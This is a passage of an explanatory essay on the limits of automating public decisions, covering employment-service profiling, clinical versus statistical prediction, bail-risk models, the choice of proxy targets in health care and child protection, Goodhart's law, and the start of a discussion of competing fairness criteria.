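# The limits of automated decision-making in government and politics

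## What is handed over when a public decision is automated

Automated decision-making in government uses software to make, or strongly shape, decisions about people or policy. The software can be as simple as a program that checks benefit claims against a register, or as elaborate as a chatbot that drafts advice for a minister. Some uses are already routine. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, report that over 60% of people in the United States live where courts use risk assessment tools when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

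Public employment services, the state offices that register people out of work and help them find jobs, use such systems too. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 of the 32 European services that answered a 2025 questionnaire used AI in some form, and 17 had an AI chatbot. *Public employment services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), from WAPES, the world association of these services, puts the share that use AI tools such as chatbots at only 4%. The two surveys cover different countries and may not have counted the same things. An employment office is still a good running example because it makes very different decisions about the same people.

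### Three decisions in one office

Some decisions consist of applying a rule. In Estonia, as of 2023, the law entitled applicants to unemployment benefit if they registered as unemployed, had at least 12 months of unemployment insurance within the previous 36, and had in general lost their job involuntarily. Software at the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund looks up these facts in state registers and issues the decision without human involvement. It has granted benefits in this way since October 2019 and refused them since February 2023. *Automated Decision-Making in The EU Member State's Public Administration* (Zolkin, Chochia and Hoffmann, 2023) argues that this is lawful because the statute gives the fund no discretion to depart from the usual result because of the facts of a case. Zolkin works for the fund, but the argument depends on the registers rather than on that affiliation,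 and the registers record whatever reason the employer entered for the job ending.

The same office also has to predict who is likely to stay unemployed and should therefore get extra help. No register holds the answer, because it lies in the future. Estonian counsellors used to weigh about 45 indicators by hand, including work history, health and the local labour market. Since 2020 they have had a predictive model. The OECD's *OTT2* (2026) describes its newest version, which revises each estimate as a jobseeker's situation changes, for instance after a training course.

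An office that has a forecast must still decide what to do about it. Junquera and Kern (2025), in *From rules to forests*, split the work into a profiling step, which estimates the unknown fact, and a decision step, which needs a principle for who gets what given that estimate. They point out that the choice of principle often rests on normative or political grounds, so human discretion remains in a system that uses a statistical model.

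That leads to the political choice of how much to spend on help, and for whom. In one American scheme, which *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* describes, the office calls people with a risk score of 20 to a mandatory training programme, then those with a score of 19, and so on until the money runs out. The cutoff depends on the budget, which the scores can't determine. The scores also can't determine who ought to come first. In *Prediction versus discretion*, Fredriksson and Rambjer describe a trade-off between helping the jobseekers at highest risk and helping those with the largest treatment effects, meaning the difference an action makes to a person's outcome compared with not acting. Someone at very high risk may gain little from a course that would greatly help someone at moderate risk. People who agree on every estimate can still disagree about which of the two to help.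 Deciding for a community whose members disagree about ends as well as facts is political judgement, and some theorists hold that no machine can take it over.

These categories overlap. Estonia's threshold of 12 months in 36 was a political choice before it became a rule, and it could have been nine months instead. Defining the outcome that a model predicts also involves a choice. German law counts unemployment as long-term after a year, while some other countries use a different cut-off.

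### Three kinds of system

A fixed-rule system checks the facts of a case against conditions that people wrote in advance and returns the result those conditions specify. The Estonian benefit software works this way.

A statistical model is a formula fitted to past cases. It estimates a new person's outcome by combining their recorded characteristics in the way that best matched the outcomes of earlier people. The Swedish Public Employment Service's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* explains to jobseekers that the agency's tool assesses their prospects by how others with similar characteristics have fared. The characteristics include age, gender, education, country of birth, municipality and the time of year the person registered.

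A language model is an AI system trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and solve tasks. It produces an answer piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation of everything before it. Governments have only recently started using language models. France Travail, the French employment service, is deploying generative AI for counsellors, jobseekers and employers, according to the OECD's *Improving Public Employment Services through Artificial Intelligence in France and Greece*.

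Public offices do not reserve each kind of system for one kind of decision. Catalonia's employment service uses fixed, written rules to forecast jobseekers' employability, which it scores from 0 to 139. Junquera and Kern found that the weights in those rules came from human intuition. Officials can ask a language model any kind of question, including how large the job-training budget should be.

### How to read a prediction

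Much of the evidence on automated decisions consists of numbers about predictions. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a person is to have a given outcome, and offices often use it to sort people into bands. Suoniemi, Moisala and Uusitalo, in *Statistical profiling of long-term unemployment*, divided Finns who lost their jobs in 1998 into five groups by score. Unemployment lasted 25 days on average in the lowest group and 336 in the highest, though some people in the highest group may have found work within a week.

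The base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. In the Catalan records that Junquera and Kern studied, the share of unemployment spells that lasted a year or more ranged from 16.6% for those that began in 2022 to 32.8% for those that began in 2020. An accuracy figure means little without the base rate. If an office had predicted that nobody who lost their job in 2022 would become long-term unemployed, it would have been correct for 83.4% of spells but would have identified none of the long ones. One of Junquera and Kern's models, set to flag only people above a high estimated risk, was correct for 83.0% of the same year's spells, yet it identified about a third of the long ones in advance. The OECD reports accuracy of over 95% for the first version of Estonia's model and an expected 98% for the second. It gives no base rate with these figures, so nobody can tell from them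 how much the model adds.

When a model predicts a quantity, such as days out of work, R² is the share of the variation in that quantity that the model accounts for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than guessing the average for everyone. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) used German administrative records on about 274,000 jobseekers to build a model that predicts the length of unemployment from facts known at its start. Its R² on new cases was 0.15, which left most of the variation between people unexplained.

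Such a model is somewhat useful for sorting people. About 15% of the German spells lasted more than a year. If the office gave extra attention to the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, it would reach 28% of these long-term cases, compared with 10% if it chose jobseekers at random. With enough staff to see a quarter of jobseekers, it would reach 56% using the same weak model, and how many staff to pay for is again the political choice.

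### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting a system's output settle a decision, and it comes in degrees. Engineers who study how people share control with machines have used ten-level scales. Four levels are enough for a public office: advice, recommendation, default and final decision.

Advice gives an official one piece of information among others. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* (2023) reports that the Flemish employment service had until then used risk scores only to help caseworkers and their managers decide whom to contact first. A recommendation goes further by naming a course of action, which the official may or may not follow. The Swedish tool classes a jobseeker as too close to the labour market for a particular support programme, suitable for it, or in need of deeper support. An employment officer then makes the assessment with access to the rest of the file.

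With a default, the output takes effect unless somebody steps in. Catalonia's system is close to this. Its written rules place each jobseeker in a group, which determines the first measure the person receives, though a caseworker can change it. A 2017 evaluation cited by Junquera and Kern found that caseworkers did so in 20% of cases. In the other 80%, they may have agreed with the tool or just been short of time. No person takes part in making a final decision, such as the Estonian grant or refusal of benefit, although the applicant can contest it afterwards.

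A system can move along this scale while its software stays much the same. The Estonian risk model began as an aid to counsellors. In a pilot from April 2026, the roughly 20% of new jobseekers with the lowest risk no longer have to attend counselling, so the score now determines whether they must see a counsellor.

### Why governments automate

Saving money is the most obvious reason to automate. In the European Commission's *Trends in PES* (2026), 62% of employment services reported staff reductions between 2023 and 2025. A 2018 OECD policy brief linked the spread of profiling tools to pressure for cost-effective public spending, the surge of jobseekers in the global financial crisis, and progress in handling data. Speed is another reason. The Estonian fund can decide a claim without hearing the applicant first because, according to Zolkin and colleagues, nothing the applicant might say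 would change what the registers contain.

Another reason to automate is consistency. Two counsellors who weigh 45 indicators by hand will not weigh them alike, and Junquera and Kern note that when caseworkers do the profiling, each has a private model that is often implicit and unknown. The wish for consistency usually stems partly from some distrust of officials, who may have favourites, bad days or prejudices. A long line of research in which simple formulas forecast better than experts has encouraged this distrust. In 2012 Sweden introduced a profiling tool that caseworkers were always to use when registering a jobseeker. *Tenure and street-level bureaucrats* describes that reform and also presents the case for discretion, which is that front-line officials know local conditions that central planners do not, and that their discretion can give the people affected more of a say. Some voters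 distrust politicians too, and would replace them with a machine that has no party or career to protect.

These motives are not always stated openly. *Performativity and Prospective Fairness* observes that the tools' promoters regularly present them as a source of objectivity. Liu and colleagues warn that a predictive system can lend legitimacy to cost-cutting. Legitimacy here means the standing that gives people bound by a decision reason to accept it even if they disagree with it. When a cut in counselling follows from a score, it is less obvious that it is a cut.

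### The argument against delegation

Objections to automating public decisions come from computer scientists, lawyers and political theorists, and they differ a good deal in tone. Most of them nevertheless have the same form:

1. Systems of this kind cannot do X.
2. A public decision of this kind requires X.
3. Therefore officials should not delegate this decision to such a system.

One could argue that the employment office should not let the score alone decide who loses support. The score is based on how similar people fared, so it cannot reflect a fact that nobody recorded, such as a sick parent the jobseeker looks after. The office must take account of such facts when it withdraws support from someone.

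Premise 1 is technical, and a new model or source of data may falsify it. Premise 2 concerns what officials owe the people they decide about, so no test of a model's performance can establish or refute it. A critic has to prove both to reach the conclusion. The conclusion also has to specify a degree of delegation, since an argument against letting software make the final decision may not apply to software that only advises. The strength of the objection also depends on how the organisation would decide without the model, which is often by crude priority categories. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual". If a hurried counsellor would also have missed the sick parent, premise 1 is true of the counsellor too, and the objection to the software is much weaker.

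The sort of limit premise 1 describes matters a good deal, because some limits disappear with better models. The main Catalan scoring rules ignore a person's earlier spells of unemployment, which are among the best predictors of a long one. Junquera and Kern compared pairs of spells in which one became long-term and the other did not. The existing score ranked the long-term spell as the higher risk 59% of the time, and their best model, which included the person's history, did so 74% of the time.

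Other limits come from the social world. The share of unemployment spells in Catalonia that became long-term rose from 24.4% for those that began in 2019 to 32.8% for those that began in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. A model fitted to earlier years could not have predicted that rise, however carefully it was fitted. It can be hard to tell which kind of limit applies. An R² of 0.15 might reflect thin records, which an office could improve, or the role of luck in finding work, which is outside its control.

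Other objections do not depend on accuracy. Even if the office could perfectly forecast every jobseeker's future, with and without each form of help, it would still have to choose between helping those who are worst off and those who would gain most. A person it turned away could accept the forecast and still ask who made that choice, and by what right.

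## When formulas decide better than officials

The best argument for letting software make a public decision comes from a century of studies comparing formulas with experts. In each study, both predicted outcomes for the same people, and researchers counted which was right more often. Experts rarely beat the formulas, even though the formulas were usually crude.

### Parole boards, counsellors and psychiatrists

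In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board, which had to decide which prisoners to release early. He chose 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He gave a point for each fact in the man's favour and used the total as the forecast. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

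Prison psychiatrists had also made forecasts. With ten points as the dividing line, Burgess's tally was right for 86% of the men it marked as likely to succeed and 51% of those it marked as likely to fail. Recht lists two psychiatrists, who were right for 85% and 80% of their predicted successes, and 30% and 51% of their predicted failures. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, instead count three psychiatrists and 3,000 men, and put the psychiatrists slightly ahead on successes and far behind on failures. Neither account gives the tally an overwhelming lead, but the psychiatrists left a sizeable share of the men undecided, presumably the harder cases, while the tally covered everybody.

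Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about 20 studies comparing expert judgement with statistical formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. By "clinical" he meant any judgement that an expert reaches informally, in the head. He asked only whether the expert or the formula forecasts more accurately, given a short list of possible outcomes and a fixed set of data. By his count, the experts won one study, which a later correction turned into a tie. In all the others, the formula did as well or better.

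The experts often had more information than the formulas. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin asked college counsellors to predict the grades of new students, and compared their predictions with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and the student's high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form that covered topics from siblings to hobbies, and an interview with the student. Their predictions were as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

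Grove and Meehl later gathered 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons, on subjects that ranged from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy and parole. They counted one method as better only if the gap was large enough to matter, for instance 60% correct against 50%. The formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in eight, and the two were about equal in 64. The eight had nothing obvious in common, and neither experience nor training made much difference to how well experts did. In most of the studies the expert had all the formula's data and more, and the formula never had more data than the expert. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues did a similar analysis of 48 predictions in 2006. According to Recht, the statistical method did better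 in 52% of them, the experts did better in 10%, and the two were roughly even in 38%.

"Formulas beat experts" is therefore a bit too strong, since nearly half of the studies in the larger collection were ties. Grove and Meehl would choose the formula in a tie because it is generally cheaper. That seems fair for a parole board with thousands of files, but less so where the public is paying partly for a conversation with an official. A formula can also beat an expert without being very accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six tools that courts use before trial. Given one defendant who went on to offend or miss court and one who didn't, the tools correctly identified which was which between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many other life outcomes are even harder to predict.

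### Why the group rate wins

Recht argues that the experts' defeat follows almost by definition from the way researchers score the contest. His derivation needs very little mathematics.

Each person has a record, which contains everything the forecaster may use, and an outcome y, which is 1 if the person reoffends and 0 if not. The forecaster gives each person a forecast p between 0 and 1. A scoring rule, fixed in advance, assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome, and the forecaster's result is the average penalty over all the people.

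Since the forecaster works from the records alone, two people with identical records must get the same forecast. So it is possible to sort people into groups with identical records and find the best forecast for one group at a time. Suppose a share q of some group reoffends. Its average penalty is then

q × (penalty for forecasting p when the person reoffends) + (1 − q) × (penalty for forecasting p when the person does not)

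This expression no longer includes the individual members. Whichever scoring rule the contest organisers choose, the best p depends on that rule and on nothing about the people in the group except q.

One common rule is the Brier score, which takes the penalty to be the squared gap between forecast and outcome, (p − y)². The group's average penalty becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², and a little algebra turns this into

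q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

No forecaster can change the first part without better records. The second part is zero only when p equals q, so the best possible forecast for everyone in the group is the group's own rate. Nobody knows that rate beforehand, but the rate among earlier people with the same record is a reasonable guess if the new people resemble them. Actuaries look up that past rate or estimate it with a statistical model. Recht calls the general phenomenon "metrical determinism", meaning that agreeing on the measure also settles which method is best.

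Suppose 100 people have identical records and 30 of them will reoffend. A formula that forecasts 0.3 for everyone has a squared error of 0.49 for each of the 30 and 0.09 for each of the other 70, which averages 0.21 (lower is better). An official has a strong feeling that ten of the 100 will reoffend, so he forecasts 0.9 for those ten and 0.3 for the rest. If the feeling is worthless, about three of the ten will reoffend and the official's score will be about 0.25, worse than the formula's. If nine of the ten reoffend, his score will be about 0.17. He matches the formula if six reoffend, and beats it only if at least seven do.

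The psychologist Gordon Allport objected to this way of thinking in 1942. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so. He argued that each delinquent is certain either to reoffend or not to, and that someone who knew all the causes could tell which. Allport may well be right about the causes, but this is little help to an official who doesn't know them. A forecaster who could see the causes would give 30 of the 100 people a 1 and the other 70 a 0, for a perfect score of zero. A forecaster who had to guess which 30 people to give a 1 would score much worse than the formula. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill made a related point about medicine in 1952, arguing that if every patient really were unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients would be useless too.

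Recht's derivation establishes an upper limit on how well anyone can predict from the same records. Officials fall below it partly because they treat like cases differently, which lowers their scores unless the differences reflect something real about the cases. The derivation doesn't prove that any particular formula beats any particular official, since an agency can fit a formula badly, and an official who knew the group rates could use them as predictions.

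Judges can differ widely in how they decide similar cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied over 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate decided similar cases alike 76% of the time, while different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. The researchers also modelled each magistrate's decisions with a small decision tree, a chart of a few yes-or-no questions about things like age and earlier warrants. For 17 of the 21, the tree reproduced at least 85% of the decisions, though the researchers raised that figure by first excluding decisions that no good tree could explain. The trees differed greatly, and those of two magistrates gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or under. The researchers do not want to replace judges with software, but defendants in Harris County already face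 something like a formula, which varies with the magistrate on duty.

### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that an expert could beat a statistical table by knowing a decisive fact that the table left out. His example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. The table still gives a 90% chance that he will go, while anyone who has seen the plaster cast would correctly put the chance near zero.

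Knowing about the broken leg lets an official distinguish between people whose records are the same. The official who was right about nine people in ten must have had information of this kind or been lucky. Reading the records more wisely would not have been enough, because all 100 were identical.

Harris County had cases much like the broken-leg cases. About 18% of the magistrates' decisions fitted none of the good decision trees. Manchanda and colleagues read the files for a sample of 100 of these decisions and attributed every one to an error in the data, charges in another county, or a detail that emerged at the hearing. One defendant had missed an earlier court date because he was in custody elsewhere. The database showed only that he had missed it, but the magistrate knew why and released him. Two other cases involved the same class of family assault charge, but one attack had been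 far more violent. The researchers did not check what the defendants did next, so it is unknown whether the exceptions improved the forecasts.

Meehl thought that when experts claim they can spot exceptions to a statistical table, somebody should record how often they are right. If an official often says "this one is different", but is right less often than the table, people should ignore those judgments. This is what he meant when he wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word".

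Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) turned this advice into a procedure in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*. They sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict which cases will have the outcome. Then they check whether the expert's opinions correlate with the outcomes inside each group. If so, the expert has information the models don't capture, and the researchers prove that a forecast using the expert's opinion in that group will beat every model of that type. They tested the procedure on chest X-rays, where the task was to spot a partly or fully collapsed lung. The models did better than the physicians on average, but for nearly 30% of patients the physicians' judgement improved the forecast, and the researchers could identify those patients in advance.

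So useful human knowledge may be fairly common in some kinds of work. Yet the experts in the 136 studies seldom beat the formulas, even though most had extra information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest an explanation. A judge sees facts that the formula lacks, but also gets tired, sees a defendant's demeanour, and picks up many other cues that predict little or nothing. An expert who acts on all of this can easily make more errors because of the useless cues than they avoid because of the occasional decisive fact. An agency can also add some of the missing facts to the formula. Once clerks start recording that a defendant was in custody elsewhere, the next version can use that information. This doesn't work for a fact so unusual that there are no past cases to learn from.

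### The New York bail study

The best-known modern comparison between formulas and officials concerns bail. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and the decision is supposed to depend on what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used records from New York City to train a model to predict this. The model combined many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The technique is now old, but the difficulties the team had to work around remain.

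The main difficulty in comparing formulas with judges is missing outcomes. Court records show what released defendants did, but nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record can make a formula look better than it is. For example, a judge might jail a man because he threatened a witness in the corridor, a fact missing from the database. The assumption would then make him look safer than he was, and a formula that would have freed him would get too much credit.

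Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this problem because New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Because cases are assigned randomly, the two judges see similar defendants. The researchers can have the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 released defendants whose outcomes are all known, so they can be compared fairly with the strict judge's 80.

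This works only for testing decisions to jail more people. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, and the team had to try a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved if released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, a 2026 paper, points out that every method of filling in these missing outcomes rests on unverifiable assumptions. Liu and colleagues note that the problem also arises outside courts. A public lender, for example, never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

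In one simulation, the model's choices cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, so the 24.7% figure does not imply a similar drop in offenses such as robbery.

The study also shows how judges go wrong. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at almost the same rate as those with a predicted risk of 48%. They gave heavy weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged with something minor, and were too hard on low-risk people facing a serious charge. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges rather than to predict crime, and even this model did better than the judges at reducing crime.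 It had presumably learned their general policy without their lapses, which suggests that inconsistency explained a good part of their errors.

Judges may also have aims that the model leaves out. They might care more about violence than about missed court dates, or hesitate to jail somebody with a job and a family. New York suited the study because the law there limited judges to predicting the defendant's conduct before trial, and the gains held up after a check for sympathy towards defendants with jobs or spouses. In 2024, Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Automating only the decisions where such mistakes occurred was a clear improvement. Whether automating all of them would help depended on the assumed aims of policy.

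Other formulas have done less well. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points score used in American courts. It made more errors than the judges did without it, and was needlessly harsh in recommending cash bail. The New York result is therefore good evidence that a carefully built model could outdo those judges at that task, but not that any tool a court buys will do so. How judges respond to a tool's advice is a separate question.

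### What the result depends on

Meehl's finding holds for questions with a short list of possible answers, such as whether a man up for parole will reoffend. If the parole board asks what would keep him out of trouble, it has no record of past outcomes to count, and Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions like that.

The facts also have to be in a form that a machine can read. This condition is much easier to meet than it was in 1954, and Recht notes that language models can now process detailed patient records. But the models can't use facts that nobody recorded, and mistakes in the records can carry over into their output. In one Harris County file, the boxes for two incompatible kinds of bail were both ticked on a form. The database listed the defendant as released without payment, but the magistrate's notes suggested otherwise.

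Conditions also have to stay stable while the formula is in use. Past rates become a bad guide after a change like the 2020 jump in long-term unemployment in Catalonia. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason. Recht contrasts them with medicine, where a risk score may stay the same for decades although it stops working within a few years. Officials don't automatically do better when conditions change, since their experience comes from the same past. Recht writes that if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them reliably.

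Finally, everyone has to agree to judge decisions by their average result, and agree on how to calculate it. A judge or a doctor may care about benefits that no score includes, and the person whose case it is has more at stake in that one decision than in the average of a thousand. Even people who are content with averages have to decide for themselves how bad each kind of mistake is compared with the other. Suppose a board must either detain or release 100 people with identical records and a 0.3 chance of reoffending. Detaining everyone means 70 needless detentions, and releasing everyone means 30 people who reoffend. The rule that minimises total harm will detain all 100 if the board thinks one reoffence is worse than about 2.3 needless detentions, and release all 100 if it doesn't.

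## Turning a public aim into a number

In every comparison between a formula and an expert, somebody had already chosen the outcome to predict. A public body starts with only a goal, such as keeping children safe or giving care to the people who need it most. No register records safety or need, so somebody has to choose a recorded quantity to stand in for the goal. That quantity is the target, and a model fitted to it will predict it even if it reflects the goal poorly.

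*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists the goals and targets of eight prediction systems, including COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants. Courts want to know how dangerous it is to release someone before trial, but the target is re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. Police miss many crimes and arrest some people who did nothing, so a model could predict re-arrest accurately and still be quite inaccurate about reoffending. The gap between arrests and crime may also differ between groups. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence of racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different races commit at similar rates.

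A public aim can be hard to turn into a number because it has several parts. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that writing down an objective requires value judgements from the start, since the designer has to weigh the parts against each other or drop some. A model for planning public transport may represent a bus only by its capacity, route and fuel level. Its best plan could then send a bus with steep steps to the stop outside a hospital.

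### Cost in place of need

The best-documented case of a bad target comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so a commercial algorithm scores patients to find those with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year, and government agencies use similar ones.

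Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. It predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, and did not use race as an input. The researchers had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and could link each score to the patient's later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outsiders rarely see all of this data for a commercial product.

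The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic entry to the programme, which admitted roughly the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with equal scores. The researchers then simulated replacing White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients from below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of automatic admissions rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

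The algorithm looked almost faultless when checked against its own target, health spending. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients can still struggle to get time off work or transport to a clinic. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite evidence that Black patients trust doctors less and that doctors treat them differently. These differences affect spending, so an algorithm that predicts spending reproduces their effects, and a more accurate one would reproduce them more closely.

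The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model, they looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black share of the top group |
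|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled between the first row and the last, even though all three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones. A buyer who looked only at accuracy might have thought the choice of target hardly mattered.

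The doctors who made the final decision on many admissions corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a target that combined health with cost. Under the original target, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new target cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. The fix needed no new statistical technique, so this limit could be removed once someone noticed it.

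The researchers accept, though, that cost was a reasonable target, because the programme existed partly to save money. A count of chronic conditions has its own gaps as a measure of illness, since it leaves out undiagnosed conditions, which are probably more common among people who seldom see a doctor. The hospital had to decide how far the programme was for saving money and how far for treating the sick, and it could not settle that from the data.

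### Removal in place of harm

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score in child protection since August 2016. When someone reports suspected neglect or abuse, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines county records, such as earlier reports and jail records, into a score from 1 to 20. The county wants to find children in danger, but most harm to children happens in private, and nobody knows its true rate.

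*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the two outcomes that the first version of the tool predicted. One was whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The other, for children whose cases the county did not investigate at first, was whether someone would report them again within two years. The screener saw the higher of the two scores.

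The county stopped using repeated reports as a target at the end of 2018. A child in the middle of a custody dispute could get a high score because relatives kept phoning about the same thing. Black children were more over-represented among reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicted reports tended to over-represent them too. In a check against hospital records, the score for repeated reports added nothing to the score for removal.

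Removal is closer to serious harm, but it is also a decision by the child protection system. If caseworkers and judges remove children more readily from some families than from others in equal danger, the model will learn to give those families higher scores. Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge this worry and tested the second version against medical records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. After a high-risk report, the odds that a child would need treatment for an injury were 1.73 times the odds after other reports. They conclude that the score detects real danger.

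The figure was 1.89 for children who were not Black and 1.41 for Black children, so a high score was a weaker sign of injury for a Black child. The researchers also looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, to check that the score wasn't just picking up children who see more doctors. They found no clear link across all children. Among children who were not Black, however, the odds of treatment for cancer were 1.68 times as high after a high-risk report, though with a wide margin of error. That fits poorly with the claim that the tool identifies only children at risk of injury from abuse.

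A tool with an imperfect target can still improve on earlier practice. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) reviewed the research and concluded that its screening tool had reduced racial disparities. In one study, the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children with the highest scores fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. The county also notes that before 2016, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. This comparison is partly circular, because the tool determined which cases counted as high risk.

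Other research seems to contradict the county's finding. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study in which following the score alone would have produced racially biased decisions, and screeners reduced the bias by overriding it. Both findings could be true, since screeners with the tool may do better than either screeners without it or the tool alone.

### When people respond to the measure

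Even a target that tracks the goal well at first may stop doing so once people know that something depends on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the law, "target" means something people are trying to reach, rather than the quantity a model predicts. The standard illustration is a story about colonial India, where the British government offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

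Wang and colleagues give a more serious example from American transplant policy. There are fewer donor kidneys than patients who need them, and one proposal would have ranked patients by a score called Life Years from Transplant, which relied on a prediction of how long each would live with a new kidney. The appeal was that each kidney would add as many years of life as possible. But younger patients tend to live longer after a transplant, so the score would have rewarded earlier kidney failure. Suppose two people have the same disease, and one keeps her kidneys working until 60 through careful diet and treatment, while the other neglects his and they fail at 45. Other things being equal, he would rank above her. The proposal was rejected partly for this reason.

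The score would have put patients who looked after their kidneys further back in the queue even if nobody had changed their behaviour. It might also have weakened the motive to keep up a difficult treatment. The objection therefore holds even though very few patients would ruin their kidneys to move up a waiting list, since dialysis is miserable and the reward is uncertain.

A score is easier to game when people can change its inputs with little effort. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants how far they agree with statements about whether violence is sometimes necessary, and a defendant can give the answer that sounds better. People applying for loans take out shop credit cards they don't need because this can raise their credit score. Such gaming makes the score less accurate and benefits people who know how it works at the expense of those who don't.

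All of this can happen without software. Teachers taught to the test long before anyone fitted a model to exam results, and a claimant can time a job to reach the 12 months that a written benefit rule requires. Not every response is harmful. If defendants learn that attending every hearing lowers their score and start turning up more often, that serves the court's aim. The designer of a target has to work out which ways of improving the number would also serve the goal. Testing on past records can't show this, because the people in those records were not yet responding to the score.

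### Choosing what counts as fair

Even after a public body has found a target everyone accepts, it must decide what it would mean for the score to treat two groups fairly. Several definitions are reasonable, but the body usually can't satisfy them all at once. Alexandra Chouldechova set out the arithmetic reason for this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

Take a score that flags some people in a group as likely to reoffend. Four quantities describe how it performs:

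- p is the group's base rate, here the share who reoffend.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the score flags anyway.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

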